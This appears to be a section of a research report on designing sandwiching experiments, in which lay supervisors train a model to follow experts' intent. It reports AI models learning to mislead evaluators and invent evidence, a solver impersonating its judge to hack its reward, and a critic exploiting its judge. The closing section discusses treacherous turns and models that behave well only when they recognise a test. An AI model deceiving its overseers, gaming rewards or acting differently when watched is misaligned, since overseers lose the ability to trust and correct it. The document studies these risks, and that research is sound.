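One simple test for leaks is to measure how well supervisors interpret new instructions without help at the start, middle and end of the experiment. Researchers assign the instructions to stages at random, so that no stage gets easier ones. If 20 supervisors each judge ten divergent items at each stage, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent correct would probably stand out from chance, but a rise to 25 would not. The test misses anything supervisors knew from the beginning, such as a hint in the guidelines, and any leak confined to particular items. It can also give a false positive, because supervisors may learn medical terms from the model, which the rules allow. A second group that judges the same unaided items but never uses the model would help to distinguish leaks from this permitted learning.

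Decoy items help detect whether someone has seen the authors' records. A decoy is an instruction whose recorded answer was chosen at random, such as a request for a list "in the usual order" when the author has randomly picked one of four possible orders. Nobody can work out the answer, so people or models who match it too often have probably seen the record. With 20 such decoys, someone guessing would match five on average, and would match ten or more only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The researchers should leave decoys out of the training data and the final score, since they would only add noise.

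A model's repeated answers about the same decoy aren't independent, so asking about each of 20 decoys 50 times gives 20 observations rather than 1,000. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) likewise treats all of a model's responses to one item as a single observation. With so few observations, the test easily misses a partial leak. If a tenth of the records had leaked, the supervisors or the model would reach ten matches less than 10% of the time. Decoys also can't detect a general hint about technical meanings, or help from an outside chatbot, because neither would reveal an arbitrary choice.

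To test whether the guidelines leak intended answers, researchers can randomly assign some supervisors to receive only instructions for using the software. If the group with the guidelines does better on divergent items but no better on the others, the guidelines have probably leaked intended answers. If it does better on both, the guidelines may just have made people more careful. Each group needs about 290 independent judgments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 per cent correct, and more if each person contributes several. The comparison would miss any leak that affects both groups equally, such as answers found through web search or AI use, or revealed by staff.

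None of these tests would detect that researchers had picked the best of ten scores, because that leak doesn't pass through the supervisors or the model. A drop from the best score to the sealed score is only weak evidence of this, because with 100 items in each set, chance alone would produce a drop of 7 points or more about 15 per cent of the time. The researchers should therefore treat the sealed score as the result, even when the drop is small.

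## Training on lay feedback and scoring the result

A score on sealed items measures how often a model follows the authors' intent. The model might have done equally well before the supervisors saw it, so the score alone can't show what lay supervision contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers have to train the model on the supervisors' judgments, test it without their help, and compare it with copies that had different training or none.

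### What a model can learn from mistaken judgments

Suppose lay supervisors judge a model's responses to 500 requests from doctors, and judge most of them correctly but misread "acute". A model trained on these judgments could learn the misreading. It could instead learn from the correct judgments to do what the doctor wants, and use its own medical knowledge to work out what that is. Or it might learn only that supervisors like short lists with clear headings.

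Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by giving the trained model new instructions that the supervisors would have misjudged. The model has to answer alone, because a supervisor in the conversation could improve its answers by asking questions or worsen them by interfering.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model might outperform the people or models that train it. A capable model may already understand the task, so a weak supervisor only has to bring that knowledge out. To test this, the OpenAI researchers used small language models as the supervisors. They trained each small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

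The large models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older model, and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. An extra training term raised that share to nearly 80 per cent. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that this term strengthens the large model's confidence in its own predictions. Results were much poorer when the models predicted which chatbot responses people would prefer, the task most like judging responses to instructions.

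A large model may be more likely to copy a human supervisor's mistakes than a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that their large models may never have learned to represent a small model's mistakes, which would make those mistakes hard to copy. But people often write "acute" to mean "severe", so a model trained on human writing could easily learn to predict what a lay supervisor will approve.

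*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how far a strong model can surpass a weak supervisor, and concludes that excessive training makes the strong model overfit to the supervisor's labels. A model might therefore follow the doctor's meaning early in training but shift to the supervisors' meaning later.

### Approval without improvement

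*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training on human feedback made models better at misleading their evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used programming problems and questions about QuALITY stories. For the stories, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming problems, the reward depended on passing the two simplest automatic tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on simple tests of their own.

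The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about the stories and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from a trained model. The table shows the results before and after training, as percentages.

| | Stories, ratings of arguments | Stories, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
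| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but afterward they defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and the evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. The imperfect rewards, rather than training itself, therefore probably caused the problem.

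Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. It cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length, which left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story. A model that couldn't find the right answer could still get a higher reward by sounding convincing.

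They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. The original first author told them that the reward models lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. But those judges had other help, such as verified quotations.

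The critics' evidence does not support their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original result. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore have made some difference. The critics also tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

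The original study is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but it may be more relevant to divergent items. A reward model without the story has to judge an argument by how convincing it sounds, and supervisors who don't know what "acute" means to a doctor are in much the same position. But the model under test has the knowledge they lack, so researchers must give it the whole instruction and its context.

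### Debate as a training reward

Researchers can also use debate to produce the reward during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The same model wrote a solution as the solver and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

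In the comparison condition, the same judge saw the solution without any criticism. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of cases by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and stayed near that level, whereas without the critic it peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic's 2-point gain is small, but the stability would be valuable in a sandwiching experiment, where researchers can't stop training at the peak because they have no expert scores to identify it.

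The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. It still sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. In mathematics, this rarely won a majority of the judge's verdicts. It could work much better on a lay supervisor who has to decide what a doctor meant, because the supervisor is unsure about the wording.

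Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the quality of the reward without training on it, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

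Debate needed a critic more accurate than the judge, and a judge that checked the criticism instead of repeating it. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check by working through that input. A lay supervisor has no comparable way to check a claim about how doctors use a word. Elasky and colleagues also found that one criticism helped about as much as a longer exchange, so an experiment on intent could start with a single criticism.

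All three studies used language models as judges. A sandwiching experiment would have to collect verdicts from people, which is slower, so researchers would probably train a reward model on a few thousand human verdicts and use it for the rest of the training. The reward model might have weaknesses that the people don't.

### The full protocol

An experiment on intent can run in the following order.

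1. The coordinator divides the instructions at random into a training set and a sealed test set, both with divergent and non-divergent items.
2. The researchers fix the oversight method, the training settings, the rule for stopping and the analysis.
3. The lay supervisors judge the model's outputs on the training instructions, with whatever help the method provides.
4. The researchers train the model on these judgments. The supervisors check the results and give more feedback until the stopping rule applies.
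5. The researchers train two more copies of the original model for comparison and leave another copy untrained.
6. The supervisors, who have now finished giving feedback, write down what they think each test instruction asks for, without any help.
7. All four models answer the test instructions alone.
8. Blinded experts classify the outputs using the authors' records.

The four models differ only in their training.

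| Model | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None beyond what the model had at the start | Reveals what the model could already do |
| Lay-trained | The supervisors' judgments | Tests the oversight method |
| Expert-trained | Experts' judgments of outputs on the same training instructions | Estimates what good feedback could achieve |
| Shuffled | The supervisors' judgments, reassigned at random | Reveals effects that don't depend on what the supervisors thought |

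The shuffled model is a useful comparison because any training can change a model. A model might get better at reading the clinic's records just from practising on them, or start to write shorter answers. If supervisors choose between pairs of outputs, the researchers train the shuffled model on the same pairs but pick each winner at random. If it improves as much as the lay-trained model, the supervisors' opinions probably didn't cause the improvement. But random rewards can also damage a model, so a lay-trained model that beats the shuffled one but not the untrained one may have gained nothing.

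The expert-trained model must be trained on the same number of judgments as the lay-trained one, or it could do better only because it had more feedback. The experts who train it should not write or score the test items, and under Cotra's rule their judgments can't be used to train the lay-trained model. Independent expert readers' scores set a separate ceiling for the test. If the expert-trained model scores far below that ceiling, the training method may be too weak to make good use of anyone's feedback.

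Some technical terms should occur in both the training and test sets, and others only in the test set. If the lay-trained model misreads "acute" but interprets the test-only terms correctly, it has learned the supervisors' meaning of one word. If it also misreads the test-only terms, it may have learned to prefer everyday meanings in general, which could do more harm.

### Intended, misread or neither

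For divergent items, the experts record whether each output matches the intended answer, the supervisors' reading, or neither. In the doctor's case, a list of every patient in the clinic would match neither. For non-divergent items, the experts record only whether each output matches the intended answer.

Here are some invented results for 100 divergent items.

| Model | Intended | Supervisors' reading | Neither |
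|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Shuffled | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| Lay-trained | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Expert-trained | 88 | 8 | 4 |

The lay-trained model follows the supervisors' misreading twice as often as the untrained one, but makes fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as getting a date wrong. The shuffled model hardly changes, so the supervisors' judgments probably caused both effects. If the researchers marked answers only right or wrong, they would see just a fall from 60 to 45 and might conclude that training had made the model less capable in general.

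Experimenters need to decide in advance how to score some outputs. A cautious model may give the doctor both lists, clearly labelled, or ask which one she wants. She might accept either response, or think it wastes her time because any colleague would have known which list she meant. The author's record should settle whether giving both lists counts as a match. It is best to count questions separately, since asking an unnecessary question usually does less harm than acting on a misreading.

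### The share of the gap recovered

Burns and colleagues introduced the usual way to summarise such results, which they call the performance gap recovered. If S is the supervisors' accuracy, M the accuracy of the model they trained, and C the ceiling, then

gap recovered = (M − S) / (C − S).

A model that matches its supervisors scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisors scores below 0.

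The value depends heavily on the starting point. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap, but they measured from the peak of the model trained without a critic:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The judge model solved 66.7 per cent of the problems when it attempted them itself. If the gap is measured from that score, as in the original formula, training with debate recovered about 76 per cent of it and training without debate about 56 per cent. Both calculations are legitimate, but the 45 per cent figure and those from Burns and colleagues measure different quantities.

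Two models can also recover the same share and behave differently. Suppose the supervisors interpret 55 per cent of the test items correctly and the ceiling is 90 per cent. Model A is right on 95 per cent of the items the supervisors got right and 44 per cent of the rest. Model B is right on 85 and 56 per cent. Their overall scores are

A: 0.55 × 95 + 0.45 × 44 = 72.05 per cent

B: 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 56 = 71.95 per cent.

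Both models therefore recovered about (72 − 55)/35, or 0.49, of the gap. Model B avoids more of its supervisors' mistakes than model A does, but keeps fewer of their correct judgments.

Models A and B score the same only because of the mix of items. On a set where the supervisors were right 80 per cent of the time, A would score 85 per cent and B 79 per cent. If they were right only 20 per cent of the time, A would score 54 per cent and B 62 per cent. Model B is therefore more promising for supervising models on work that people mostly misjudge, while model A would be safer for everyday requests. Researchers should report both accuracies along with the gap recovered, and say how many of the remaining mistakes followed the supervisors' reading.

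The formula also leaves out the untrained model's score. This mattered less in the original study, because Burns and colleagues started from models that had learned to continue text but did not readily follow instructions. A current assistant may follow most instructions before a supervisor gives any feedback. If it starts at 70 per cent in the example, it has recovered 0.43 of the gap before training, and training adds only 2 of the 20 available points. If it starts at 78 per cent, a trained score of 72 still recovers 0.49 of the gap, even though training made the model worse.

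The measure is unreliable when the gap between the supervisors' score and the ceiling is small. If the supervisors scored 85 per cent and the ceiling was 90, a one-point change in the model's score would change the result by 0.2. Small gaps will often occur on non-divergent items, where the supervisors already understand the instructions, and the plain percentages are enough for those items.

### How many items and how many supervisors

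With 100 test items, the gap recovered in the example could lie anywhere between 0.23 and 0.74, even if the researchers knew the supervisors' accuracy and the ceiling exactly.

Comparing models on the same items is more precise, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose this happens on 20 per cent of items for the lay-trained and untrained models. If the lay-trained model is right on 75 per cent of those, its advantage is 10 percentage points, and researchers need about 150 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If it is right on 55 per cent, its advantage is 2 points, and they need about 3,900 items. To distinguish model A from model B by their accuracy on the misjudged items, researchers would need roughly 270 such items, or 600 items in total, if the two models' answers were unrelated.

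More items cannot make up for having too few supervisors. If 20 people's judgments all go into one model, the test can establish how good that model is, but another 20 people might have produced a different one. The researchers want to know about lay supervision in general, so they need several groups of supervisors, each training its own copy. Let g be the number of groups and n the number of test items. The standard error of the average improvement is then roughly

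√(a²/g + b²/n),

where a is the standard deviation between groups and b the standard deviation between items. Assume that a is 6 points and b is 44, about what the 10-point example implies.

| Groups | Items | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 400 | 3.3 |

Using six times as many groups helps more here than using ten times as many items. With a single group, the researchers could not estimate a. It is also hard to estimate from three groups, for which the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 4.3 standard errors instead of about 2. With six groups, the margin is 2.6 standard errors. Part of the variation will come from chance in the training itself, which researchers can measure by training two copies of the model on the same judgments.

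Dividing the supervisors into groups gives each model less feedback. If 24 supervisors can provide 6,000 judgments, six groups of four leave 1,000 for each model, which may be too few to change it much. It may be better to start with two large groups and add more if the first results look promising.

Wen and colleagues accounted for one of these sources of variation, the differences between evaluators. Training the model raised the error rates of 71, 76 and 90 per cent of the evaluators in their three settings, and tests comparing each evaluator's two error rates gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. A few gullible evaluators therefore can't explain the result. But the evaluators judged the finished models and did not train them, so the tests can't measure how much the outcome would vary with different feedback.

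### Models that behave well only while being tested

A large and well-run experiment could still give a false result if the model recognised the test. The model might follow the doctor's intent while experts were checking and pursue some other aim afterwards. In what is known as a treacherous turn, a capable AI system behaves well in training to protect itself and causes harm later. Cotra raised this possibility as an objection to her own proposal.

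Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. He saw some value in building a system that does not fool easily fooled people while others can check. His conditions were that the system is not too capable, that the researchers do not try too many times, and that the system does not anticipate that harder-to-fool people will check its answers. The last condition is difficult to meet now because descriptions of sandwiching have been public since 2021, and a current model's training data may well include them.

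Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to expose treachery, and said she was very uncertain how relevant they were. But she argued that few other lines of research tackled the problem directly, and that smaller acts of treachery would probably appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them. She also thought much of the danger came from more mundane failures, in which developers train a system towards the wrong goal without any deception on its part.

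Her last point is the most relevant to intent. The experiment can detect a model that has learned from its supervisors that "acute" means "severe", because the model has no reason to hide this and will give the wrong list to anyone who asks. Her expectation about small acts of treachery is less reassuring, because such acts would expose only models that conceal their aims badly. Researchers could learn a lot from those models and still miss a more capable one.

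Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, a colleague at the institute, put more hope in examining what happens inside a model. Rohin Shah, another commenter, suggested that people who could follow a model's reasoning could reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason. Cotra worried that the model might learn to look good to whatever tool the researchers used. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable during training, but said it would be too late once a model was actively trying to trick the tools. In a sandwiching experiment, the cautious course is to record the model's reasoning and examine it after the test, without using it as a reward.

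Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler kind of bad intent by telling the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. The reward favoured correct answers throughout, so a model that planned to behave badly only after training would have improved in the same way.

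Researchers can make the test harder to recognise by hiding some of its items among ordinary requests. Suppose a model follows the author's intent 90 per cent of the time when it identifies an item as a test and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 95 per cent of the obvious test items, it will score 87 per cent on them, which could be mistaken for its normal performance. If it recognises only half of the hidden items, it will score 60 per cent on those, and the gap will show that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. But a model that recognised the hidden items as often as the obvious ones would score 87 per cent on both, and the comparison would miss the problem.
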